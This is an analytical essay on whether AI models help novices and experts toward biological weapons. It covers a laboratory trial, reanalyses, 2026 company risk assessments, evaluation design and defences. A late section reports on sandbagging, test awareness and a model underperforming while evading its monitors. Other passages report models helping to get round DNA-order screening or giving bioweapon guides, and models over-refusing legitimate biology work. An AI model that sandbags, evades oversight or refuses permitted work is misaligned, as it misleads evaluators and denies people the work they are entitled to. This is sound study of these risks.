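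Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and worked on five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small amounts of liquid. The next three, the core tasks, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The fifth was measuring genetic material. The organisers chose low-risk materials and unconnected tasks so that the products could not be combined into anything dangerous. They set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to pick their materials from a stock list that included things they didn't need, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

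The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The researchers had also worked out from pilot simulations what they expected to see:

| Core task | Expected, internet | Expected, AI | Actual, internet | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 58% | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
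| Producing a harmless virus | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

They had expected AI to help most with assembling DNA, but it was the only task on which the AI group did worse. The task was also far harder for both groups than expected. The experts and forecasters in the companion survey by Parry and colleagues were also too optimistic, predicting that 12% of participants would complete all three tasks with the internet and 27% with AI.

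### What nine completions can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. The test of whether AI helped gave a p-value of 0.759. The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. On these figures alone, AI could have done anything from cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

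The range is so wide because one or two people could change the result, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out. If two more people had finished with AI, its completion rate would have been 18% higher than the internet group's instead of 21% lower. With five completions in the internet group, the AI group would have needed at least 13 for a significant result, a ratio of about 2.6. The researchers had planned for a 90% chance of detecting the effect they expected. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the trial's main paper, estimates that with so few completions the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

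The trial is more informative about absolute completion rates. The 95% confidence interval for the AI group's rate runs from about 2% to 13%, so the 40% in the researchers' plan and the 27% that forecasters predicted are both very unlikely. The interval for the difference between the groups runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 7 in favour of the AI group. Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, had assumed a 10-point gain in an earlier calculation of the risk of an epidemic. That assumption was about a future AI system, so the trial does not refute it, but models from mid-2025 probably did not help that much under these conditions.

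To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a test registered in advance, but it uses far more of the laboratory data than a count of the nine completions does.

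A fivefold effect, which Vaccaro and colleagues gave as an example of a worrying result, therefore looks very unlikely for these models, but a doubling remains possible. According to Parry and colleagues, the forecasters thought that if a future repeat of Active Site's trial found a fivefold effect, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be only about twice as high.

### Signs of help along the way

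AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The AI group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher, with a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That p-value comes from a test for improvement only, and a test for a difference in either direction would have given about 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the gap was larger (80% against 63%) and statistically significant. People with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average and needed fewer attempts. This is decent evidence of a modest benefit on one task, though it would be stronger if the researchers had singled out that task beforehand.

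It is also a little surprising, because growing cells depends heavily on what a person sees and does, and sceptics would have expected AI to help least there. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a teacher or a chatbot, so tacit knowledge was less of an obstacle on this task than many people had assumed. The paper describes that success rate as much higher than expected, although the researchers had assumed 53% when planning the trial.

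The researchers also split the tasks into smaller steps and tracked 22 of them. On 21 of those steps, the completion rate was higher in the AI group. (The figure in Active Site's shorter summary is 16 of 17.) The same people went through all the steps, so these 21 results are not independent. In a model that accounted for how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. AI may therefore have helped people progress without helping many more of them finish within eight weeks. With more time, that progress might lead to success, but the trial couldn't test this.

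Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. That makes sense for physical work, where watching someone's hands can be better than reading a description.

Some of the AI group may also have used the models badly. Its members sent an average of 23 messages a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though models can often diagnose a problem from a photograph. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. This is evidence against the idea that using AI more would have been enough to improve results, but asking better questions might have helped.

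### A fourfold effect on written tasks

Also in February 2026, Zhang and colleagues published a study of novices working on biology problems at a computer. It found that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Ten participants with backgrounds such as English or philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks. They usually did one task each, with or without AI, and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

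The critical blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the scores behind the ratio were low. Average accuracy was about 5% without AI and 17% with it. Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the published ratio must come from a more elaborate calculation, but the effect is large either way. People with AI still got most answers wrong, even though they beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

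The written tests also depended heavily on ten people. Alternating the conditions accounts for differences in their ability, but ten people are too few to represent novices. Some participants across the study had also tested language models or practised writing prompts before, so they may have been better than most beginners at getting answers from AI. Even so, the models often did better on their own than with participants using them. About 90% of participants told Zhang and colleagues that they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information despite the models' safeguards.

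The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on written work. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable plan for recreating a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the success rate rose by a smaller factor. AISI did not publish the success rates, but odds 4.7 times as high could mean a rise from 5% to about 20%, or from 50% to about 82%.

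At first, these results look hard to reconcile with Active Site's. The lowest ratio in Zhang and colleagues' interval is 2.63, and the highest in Active Site's is 2.62, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The physical skill that laboratory work requires isn't enough on its own to explain it. A lack of skill lowers both groups' success rates, but it shrinks the ratio between them only if it affects the AI group more. Suppose AI raises the number of people who know what to do from 10 in every 100 to 40, and half the people in each group have the skill to do it. Then 5 succeed without AI and 20 with it, which is still a fourfold difference.

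Part of the explanation is that AI had less room to improve on the internet group's results in the laboratory. Many of the written questions were hard to answer by searching, whereas the laboratory tasks used common techniques, and people had weeks to look them up and watch videos. A fourfold effect was impossible on either task because too many people succeeded without AI. In the internet group, 55% grew cells, so even perfect help could have raised success by a factor of 1.8 at most (100 ÷ 55), and 78% completed the warm-up, which left even less room for improvement.

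There was still room for AI to help with assembling DNA, where only 18% of the internet group succeeded. Much of that task resembles a written problem, so a strong result in Zhang and colleagues' study should have carried over to the laboratory on this task. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told the Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

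AISI has also reported that in its internal laboratory studies, novices could succeed at difficult practical tasks with AI, and those who used the model more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. Active Site found no clear link between use and success. But AISI gave no numbers, and no success rate for people without AI. Persistent people may ask more questions and also do better experiments, in which case the link would be weak evidence that AI helped.

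### Bad advice or unskilled hands

In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which used participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to find out where participants had gone wrong in the DNA task.

Participants first had to select the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and choose a method for joining them, which they could do entirely at a computer. Then they had to do the laboratory work. In Active Site's original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials had asked for the right ones, which suggested that the first part had gone well. Only 12 of those 56 (21%) then succeeded, so the physical work looked like the main obstacle.

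But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, some right and some wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had actually used in their last attempt:

| | People with AI |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the AI group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

Twenty-seven people had used the wrong materials and another four had used the wrong method, so their last attempts would have failed however skilfully they worked. Of the 29 who could have succeeded, 12 (41%) did.

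Rodriguez and colleagues say the rate for hands-on work could be "as high as" 41%. It may be lower, because the 29 people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory, and the other 31 might have done worse even with the right materials. As an upper estimate, suppose better advice had led all 60 to the right choices and 41% of them had succeeded. About 25 people in the AI group would then have completed the task, or 32% of the 77, compared with 18% of the internet group. That would be a 1.8-fold effect, whereas the trial found none.

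The reanalysis makes it harder to use the trial as proof that novices lack the physical skill for this work. But it doesn't show that physical skill is unimportant, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed. The table covers only people with AI, so it can't show how often the internet group made the same mistakes.

The researchers then compared the mid-2025 models with models from 2026. The newer models no longer made several of the mistakes that had mattered, and they handled poorly written questions much better. Novices ask many such questions, so this improvement could be as important as higher scores on expert exams. AISI had reported in 2025 that models still did poorly on the related problem of designing a piece of DNA from start to finish, so this was a known weakness that developers could reduce.

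Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that a new trial could find more uplift. That is a reasonable prediction, but it isn't a measurement of uplift. A correct answer helps only if the user recognises it, follows it and does the physical work. Better advice on one computer-based step is also weak evidence about the other tasks. Even with AI, the success rate on the virus-production task was only 18%, and completion required success at all three core tasks.

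### Out of date on publication

Righetti wrote in a post for METR (2026), the day after the paper's release, that four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. Participants received new models from the three companies as they came out, but OpenAI's GPT-5 arrived only about two weeks before the trial ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Most of the laboratory work relied on models from the spring.

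The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out on 18 February 2026, almost six months later. Its reference list includes the safety documents for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, two models that no participant had used. Claude Opus 4 was about nine months old by then. Recent estimates suggest that effective compute grows 14-fold to 20-fold a year, or by a factor of about 7 to 9.5 in nine months. This is more than the sixfold safety margin in Anthropic's original policy, so even if the trial had clearly ruled out danger for Opus 4, the company would have learned rather little about its newest model.

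Such delays are hard to avoid in this kind of trial. Four people worked full-time for more than a year to design and pilot the tasks, get ethical approval and recruit participants. A company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Righetti thought a shortage of people able to organise such trials was a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark is much cheaper to repeat, but Righetti points out that models often outscore the experts on it within months.

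The internet group's results will probably stay useful longer than the AI group's. The AI group's results apply to the models of mid-2025, while the internet group's results show what beginners can do without AI, which people had disagreed about and nobody had measured well. Righetti thought that this baseline would make a later trial much easier to interpret if it found, for example, a gain of 15 percentage points. The baseline will also change as videos and search tools improve, but probably more slowly than the models.

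The published result is also a useful check on forecasts. Anyone who now predicts a large effect from 2026 models should explain why the link between test scores and laboratory success will be stronger than it was in 2025. The reanalysis gives one such reason, which a new trial could test.

### Trials that could keep pace

Righetti proposed running in-depth trials about every six months, alongside faster tests of each new model. The trials would show how much the fast tests were worth, and the fast tests would cover models released in between. This is sensible, but the time it takes to publish matters as much as the time between trials. The table shows how long ago the most recent published trial would have ended:

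| A trial ends | Time from end to publication | Age of the latest published result |
|---|---|---|
| Every 6 months | 6 months | 6 to 12 months |
| Every 3 months | 6 months | 6 to 9 months |
| Every 6 months | 1 month | 1 to 7 months |

Running trials twice as often reduces the average age of the latest published results from 9 months to 7.5. Publishing within a month instead reduces it to 4. Researchers could publish faster by finishing the analysis code before the trial ends and releasing the main figures before the full paper. Developers could also receive the results privately first, though the public would then have to rely on them to act.

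Replaying old questions is the quickest way to update a trial. Researchers put the questions participants asked in 2025 to each new model and check the answers, which needs no laboratory or new volunteers. They should include questions the old models answered correctly as well as those they got wrong, because otherwise the new model can only look better and nobody will notice new mistakes. A replay also stops being realistic after the first answer, because a participant who had received better advice would have asked something different next. A replay can still show that a particular obstacle has gone, which helps researchers decide when to pay for another trial.

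Righetti also suggested a continuous trial, in which new participants keep joining and researchers watch how they perform as new models come out. A permanent laboratory and staff would remove most of the preparation time. The trial would need a steady supply of beginners, because volunteers are no longer novices after eight weeks of practical tasks. Some beginners would need to have only the internet, since the public's general skill may also be changing. For written tests, researchers can keep a standing panel and give it new questions, roughly as Zhang and colleagues did with their ten participants.

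The difficulty is that these trials need many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from Active Site's baseline of 6.6%, a trial using a conventional statistical test would need about 320 people in each group, making the whole trial roughly four times the size of Active Site's. Righetti noted that letting existing participants use another model is easy and adds little to the cost, which is true if the aim is to measure what AI as a whole does for novices. But to measure one new model separately, researchers would need another large group who used only that model, and the model might be old by the time they had recruited enough people.

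Trials in stages would need fewer people. In the DNA task, researchers could test novices' choice of materials and method in an afternoon at a computer. A smaller group could go on to the laboratory if a new model improved those choices, since otherwise there would be little reason to expect it to improve the finished product. More people succeed at single steps than at the whole sequence, so a trial of one step can detect a given ratio with fewer participants. But researchers would still have to estimate how gains at separate steps combine. Steph Guerra calls such studies "snapshots" in RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), and says researchers rely on them because the risk across a whole attack is so hard to test.

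Karnofsky proposed letting some novices message a human expert in place of a future model. The results would stay relevant much longer, through several generations of models. Active Site's trial had no such group, so it doesn't show how many beginners can complete the core tasks when the advice is nearly always right. The 41% from the reanalysis is a rough substitute for one task, and it comes from people who selected themselves by making the right choices. A group with expert advice would give a much better estimate, though not a strict upper limit, because a future model might explain things better than the expert or be available at all hours.

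Righetti argued that companies should have safeguards ready before the results arrive, whatever the trial's design, partly because filters improve with use. Righetti thought it might be tolerable to release a closed model before running the trial if misuse was unlikely in the meantime, since the company could tighten the safeguards after a bad result. The developer of an open-weight model would need evidence before release, either about the model itself or from a comparison with an earlier one. Righetti also wanted researchers to start piloting trials with trained biologists immediately. These will probably take even longer to arrange, because experts are harder to recruit and success in new research is harder to define.

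## Where assessments stand in 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic was running exercises with teams of experts. The company now treats its most capable models as able to help people with basic technical training make known weapons. In 2025, when it first turned on stronger safeguards, it knew only that it could not rule this out. Anthropic and OpenAI have since turned to the harder question of whether a model can replace the few experts who might make new weapons.

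### From known weapons to new ones

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, a model at that time reached CB-2 if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

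An invented example shows why experts matter even though they are few. Over ten years, ten novices try to use a known germ, and AI raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds 0.2 to the expected number of attacks. In the same period, one expert team tries to make something new, and AI raises its chance from 1% to 2%. That adds only 0.01, but if the new weapon would kill a hundred times as many people, the added harm is five times as large. The comparison depends heavily on how many expert teams would try, which nobody knows.

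Anthropic became less sure of its position on CB-2 during the year. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that the model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the April wording, almost the only open question was then how destructive the resulting weapon would be.

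Anthropic then updated its threshold for new weapons, a policy change listed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). By September it was describing CB-2 as "functionally replacing rare expert talent". The new definition is easier to test, because evaluators can check whether a team still needs its specialist but can't run an experiment on damage worse than COVID-19. But changing the definition so soon after a close call makes it harder to compare one model with the next.

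*Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September model's system card, reports that experts mostly agreed Claude Mythos 5.1 could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Some rated it a knowledgeable specialist, but none thought it a world-leading expert. The gaps are more reassuring when the user is a novice, who may never notice them, than when the users are a team of experts, who may be able to fill them without help.

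### Anthropic's expert teams

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Before the release, teams with relevant expertise had 16 hours to work with the model on either bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals, presumably as safe stand-ins for weapons work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

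The teams had sixteen hours, or two working days, so by the graders' estimates Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast. If the Opus 5.5 teams had the same limit, that model made them about 4.2 times as fast. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. These are all opinions about how the work would have gone without AI, because the published comparison is with a grader's estimate rather than with a team that worked without it. A model might also raise the estimate by helping people write longer reports that are no better.

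The feasibility scores are more reassuring. In 16 hours over two days, the teams produced plans that might otherwise have taken three weeks, but the graders did not think the plans would work. A real expert team could keep working and use the time it had saved to correct its plan, and an exercise this short can't show how far that team would get in six months.

Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered. The model cited papers that were only loosely relevant and overrated the novelty of small variations. Teams also had trouble with the software and tools around the model, so the exercise may have understated what it could do for them. Anthropic decided that the model did not meet CB-2, and Mowshowitz agreed.

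Outsiders had criticised the evidence for the same decision about Mythos 5.1. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably fell short of CB-2, but objects that the finding rested on subjective grading by possibly fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed the model's help with chemical weapons. It also finds no sign that Anthropic asked any third party to check its conclusions on chemical and biological risk, although outsiders had examined the model for other dangers.

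The reviewers suspected that one automated test, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours for the task, while the model had a budget of one million tokens (chunks of text), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times as many resources, but their own wage figures of $150 to $250 an hour put the ratio at 6 to 15, not counting the cost of the model's computer hardware. Giving the model ten times the budget would cost only a few hundred dollars, which is very little to spend on checking such an important decision.

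### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November and rated it High for biological and chemical risk, one level below Critical. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a Critical model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or use laboratory equipment to complete the whole process without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the two levels. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that scores fell slightly on the High tests and rose slightly on the Critical tests. OpenAI has already begun preparing for a model that crosses the Critical threshold, and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards.

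The company also tried several new kinds of test, four of which Stephen Turner (2026) describes in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one, Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a hypothesis. The answers come from 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly, so the model can't have memorised them. The sample is small, so scores are imprecise. A model that called 15 of the 21 results correctly would have a 95% confidence interval from about 50%, which is no better than chance, to 86%.

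In EUREKA-Bench, models propose new computational methods in biology, and OpenAI scores each method separately for accuracy and novelty. The separate novelty score addresses the weakness Anthropic's graders had noticed, since a model can do accurate work without an original idea. OpenAI reasons that open-ended scientific creativity could lead to threats that are hard to anticipate.

The research group Sequitur used a simulation to test how much laboratory work the model could do by itself. The model had to plan weeks of work on three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance once it had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so a good result would be weak evidence of what an attacker without one could do. OpenAI has not yet decided what score on this test would be worrying.

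In the fourth test, two leading experts in pandemic science used a version of the model without safeguards to look for dangerous new ideas. They deliberately kept their prompts short and open-ended, to imitate someone without specialised knowledge, and reported that the model had difficulty combining known concepts into creative or novel threats. This is good evidence that the model does not readily give beginners dangerous ideas, but weaker evidence about how much it could help an expert who already had one.

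Outside testers disagreed about how much the model had improved. Mowshowitz notes that Sequitur found large gains in its own evaluation. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports "mixed changes" and no distinct step up. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above the experts' 21.6%, but it did worse than earlier models on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. Models are already so far ahead of the experts that a gain of a few more points is very little help to a developer in judging whether a model has reached CB-2 or Critical.

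SecureBio's most important finding was that an early version of the model, with the separate biology filters switched off, refused only 2.1% of requests for help in getting round the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Earlier models had refused all these requests, and so did a new version that OpenAI then supplied. With the filters on, every version refused them all. SecureBio got access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, so outside testers found the fault and the company fixed it within 18 days. This is a strong argument for testing each model before release, even when nobody expects its abilities to have changed much.

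### Thresholds without a number

Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.2 may well be right, but it is unclear what result would have changed it. Mowshowitz asked for "clarity on what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". Without such a number, a company can compare each model with the last, find it moderately better, and conclude each time that it has not reached the threshold.

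In the expert-team exercise, the estimated time to reproduce the teams' work rose by a factor of about 1.8 between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Four more rises of that size would take it from 15 working days to about 150, and a fifth would take it past a full working year. At some point along the way, most people would agree that the model was replacing rare experts, but there is no published rule for identifying that point. Mowshowitz thought the increase from Opus 5.5 to Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to have crossed the line, but doubted that the method would detect a real step change in advance.

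OpenAI does publish some numbers. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports on GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model that OpenAI released to approved organisations on 30 October. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but looser limits on what it will answer. On a test of risky biological knowledge, GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and scored 63.3%, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and scored 78.3%. The 15-point gap comes from the looser limits.

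OpenAI then calculated a score for GPT-Rosalind-6 that counts every refusal as a correct answer. The result was 85%, above OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80% for High. This method probably overstates what the model knows, but it provides a sensible safety margin, and outsiders can check the arithmetic. However, the score comes from a written test, so relating it to a novice's chance of making a weapon still requires judgement.

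Companies can also lower their assessments of risk. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, after employees kept finding problematic answers. The lower rating may have been correct, because OpenAI had treated GPT-5 as High partly to prepare for later models. But a company with a commercial interest in fewer restrictions should be able to show the evidence that led it to lower a rating.

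*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on which obstacles a model has made easier to overcome. It notes that Anthropic had already added protections in response to CB-2 without deciding that Mythos 5 had reached it. A company could, for example, promise an outside review once any expert team's report scored 5 for feasibility, and stronger safeguards once a quarter of the reports did. Those numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, but they would be better than none because the company would have chosen them before it had a finished model to sell.

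Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to *Section 2* of the summary of the Mythos Preview assessment, the company now puts less weight on ruling abilities in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes regular reports on the risk from all its models. When a new model is "significantly more capable", the company must discuss how that model affects the previous report.

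There is a good case for this, because an overall assessment can take account of safeguards, likely attackers and evidence that doesn't fit into a score, and a pass-or-fail test is of little use once every new model fails it. But the 2023 policy required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below a threshold, and a company can hardly fail to meet a duty that only requires it to discuss the risks. Mowshowitz raised a related worry about Anthropic's assessments of whether its models behave as intended, which describe each model by how it differs from the last. A company can keep relying on an argument this way long after it has stopped being convincing, because no single change seems large enough to overturn it.

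Better numbers would not remove the need for judgement. In August 2026, Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, published *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, a review of what biosecurity tests of AI measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. For expert teams, even a feasibility score of 9 would not measure how many such teams want a weapon, whether they could build one, or whether anyone would notice them trying.

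### Models that suspect a test

Assessments also assume that a model performs as well in a test as it would for a real user. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. OpenAI found more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

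For biology, the main concern is *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Suppose a model could answer 70% of the questions on a test, but half the time it suspects it is being tested and deliberately gets wrong a third of the questions it could have answered correctly. It would score about 58%. That 12-point drop is four times the gain SecureBio measured on the virology test between GPT-6 Astra and its successor, so even occasional sandbagging could hide several generations of progress.

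Mowshowitz thought sandbagging was the best explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's uneven results in biology, whether or not the model did it consciously. That is possible, but a more ordinary explanation is that the tests measure different skills, and a new model often improves at some and gets worse at others. Astra also got one of the highest scores yet on the Virology Capabilities Test, which would be unlikely if it were hiding its knowledge of biology.

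Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is still a serious possibility because testers might not notice it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the model could underperform on purpose without its monitors catching it. OpenAI found this largely by instructing the model to evade the monitors, so the result shows what the model can do, not what it normally does. Until testers can detect sandbagging reliably, a high score is better evidence than a low one, because few models score well by accident but a low score can mean a lack of ability or effort. Developers can reduce the problem by making tests look like ordinary work, or by training a copy of the model to do its best on the task.

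### What the filters cost

Anthropic offers each of its newest models in two forms. Claude Fable has strong filters for biology and computer security and is available to everyone, while Claude Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it deliberately kept the model from answering almost all biology questions and sent them to a less capable model instead.

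Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why. The company believed that Fable 5 could give a malicious person significant help they could not find elsewhere, and that the answer to the same question can help someone make a weapon or a medicine. Making a live vaccine, for example, means growing the germ it protects against. A more precise filter would have taken weeks or months to develop, and Anthropic did not want to withhold the model from everyone else in the meantime.

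In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. Safeguards also made it harder for Turner to check the review of biosecurity tests. Turner had set a group of Claude agents to compare the draft with its sources, but nearly every model Turner tried refused at some point because of the subject. Turner eventually checked the paper by hand.

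An update in August then cut the number of blocked requests by about 85%, mostly by letting through everyday questions about health, education and clinical work. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic said its safeguards were just as robust. If nothing else had changed, 100 blocked requests at launch would have become 15 in August and 9 in November.

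This supports the argument that a company can start with a crude safeguard and refine it later. The remaining burden falls on people doing serious biology, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks. Organisations that need a model for those tasks have to apply for access to Mythos.

OpenAI has faced the opposite complaint, that its models refuse too little. The Decoder reports that hundreds of people asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons, and that some received step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report anyone to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It is unclear how much the guides added to what people could find online, and many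 of those asking may have just been curious. Still, a filter that is too loose also does harm, which is much harder to count than blocked questions.

### Amodei's restatement

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Amodei returned to his 2023 warning. He wrote that by mid-2025, models might already have been doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. He thought they were probably approaching the point where, without safeguards, they could help someone with a scientific or technical degree outside biology through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

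His argument had also shifted since 2023, when he concentrated on missing pieces of knowledge. He now stressed that people with the skill to cause a pandemic are usually educated and have careers and a lot to lose, while those who most want to kill are usually less capable. A patient AI guide could give the less capable group that skill, which is why AI help for novices would still be a concern after companies had begun to worry about experts.

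The essay is more specific than the 2023 testimony, but the public evidence for "doubling or tripling" is thin. Anthropic's planning trial of Claude Opus 4 had found a gain of about that size, but only in scores for written plans. Active Site's laboratory trial, published a month after the essay, did not find a doubling but could not rule one out.

### Measures that help whatever the date

Open-weight models leave less time to prepare, because once a model that anyone can download matches today's protected ones, no company can filter its answers. That strengthens the case for defences outside the models, such as checks on DNA orders, early detection of outbreaks, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines.

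An example with invented numbers shows how much the value of each measure depends on when AI becomes dangerous. In it, the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.1% now and rises to 0.6% once AI is dangerous, while the yearly chance of an equally bad natural pandemic is 1%. Filters prevent 80% of the attacks that AI adds, DNA checks prevent 30% of all attacks, and public defences prevent 30% of disasters from either cause. The table shows how many disasters each measure would prevent, on average, in 100 decades under these assumptions.

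| | AI is dangerous now | In five years | Never in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on models | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| DNA checks | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Public defences | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.3 |

Filters are very valuable if the danger is near and worthless if it never comes, so people who disagree about when it will come will also disagree about filters. Public defences keep more than two-thirds of their value even if the warnings are completely wrong, because they also work against natural diseases. DNA checks are worth having in every case, but with these numbers most of their value still depends on AI making attacks more likely.

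There is a strong argument for putting such measures first. Sceptics who think physical work is the real obstacle and forecasters who expect danger next year can both support them without settling what a benchmark score means. The measures also don't stop biologists from asking questions.

The measures have weaknesses. DNA checks work well only if nearly all suppliers make them, since an attacker can look for one that doesn't. The checks also have to keep up with AI. On SecureBio's test of getting round them, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8% without its safeguards, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%. Public defences are slow and expensive, and in his essay Amodei doubted they could be enough, because a disease spreads by itself while a response takes organised work by many people.

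These weaknesses are a reason to layer several measures, as RAND recommends. If a filter, a DNA check and a check by some other supplier each stop 60% of attempts, 6.4% get past all three (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If attackers can avoid the filter by using an unprotected model, 16% get through. The true figures would probably be higher, because a model good enough to help attackers past one barrier may help them past the others. Strengthening the barriers outside the models takes years, so governments that wait for proof about the models will start late.
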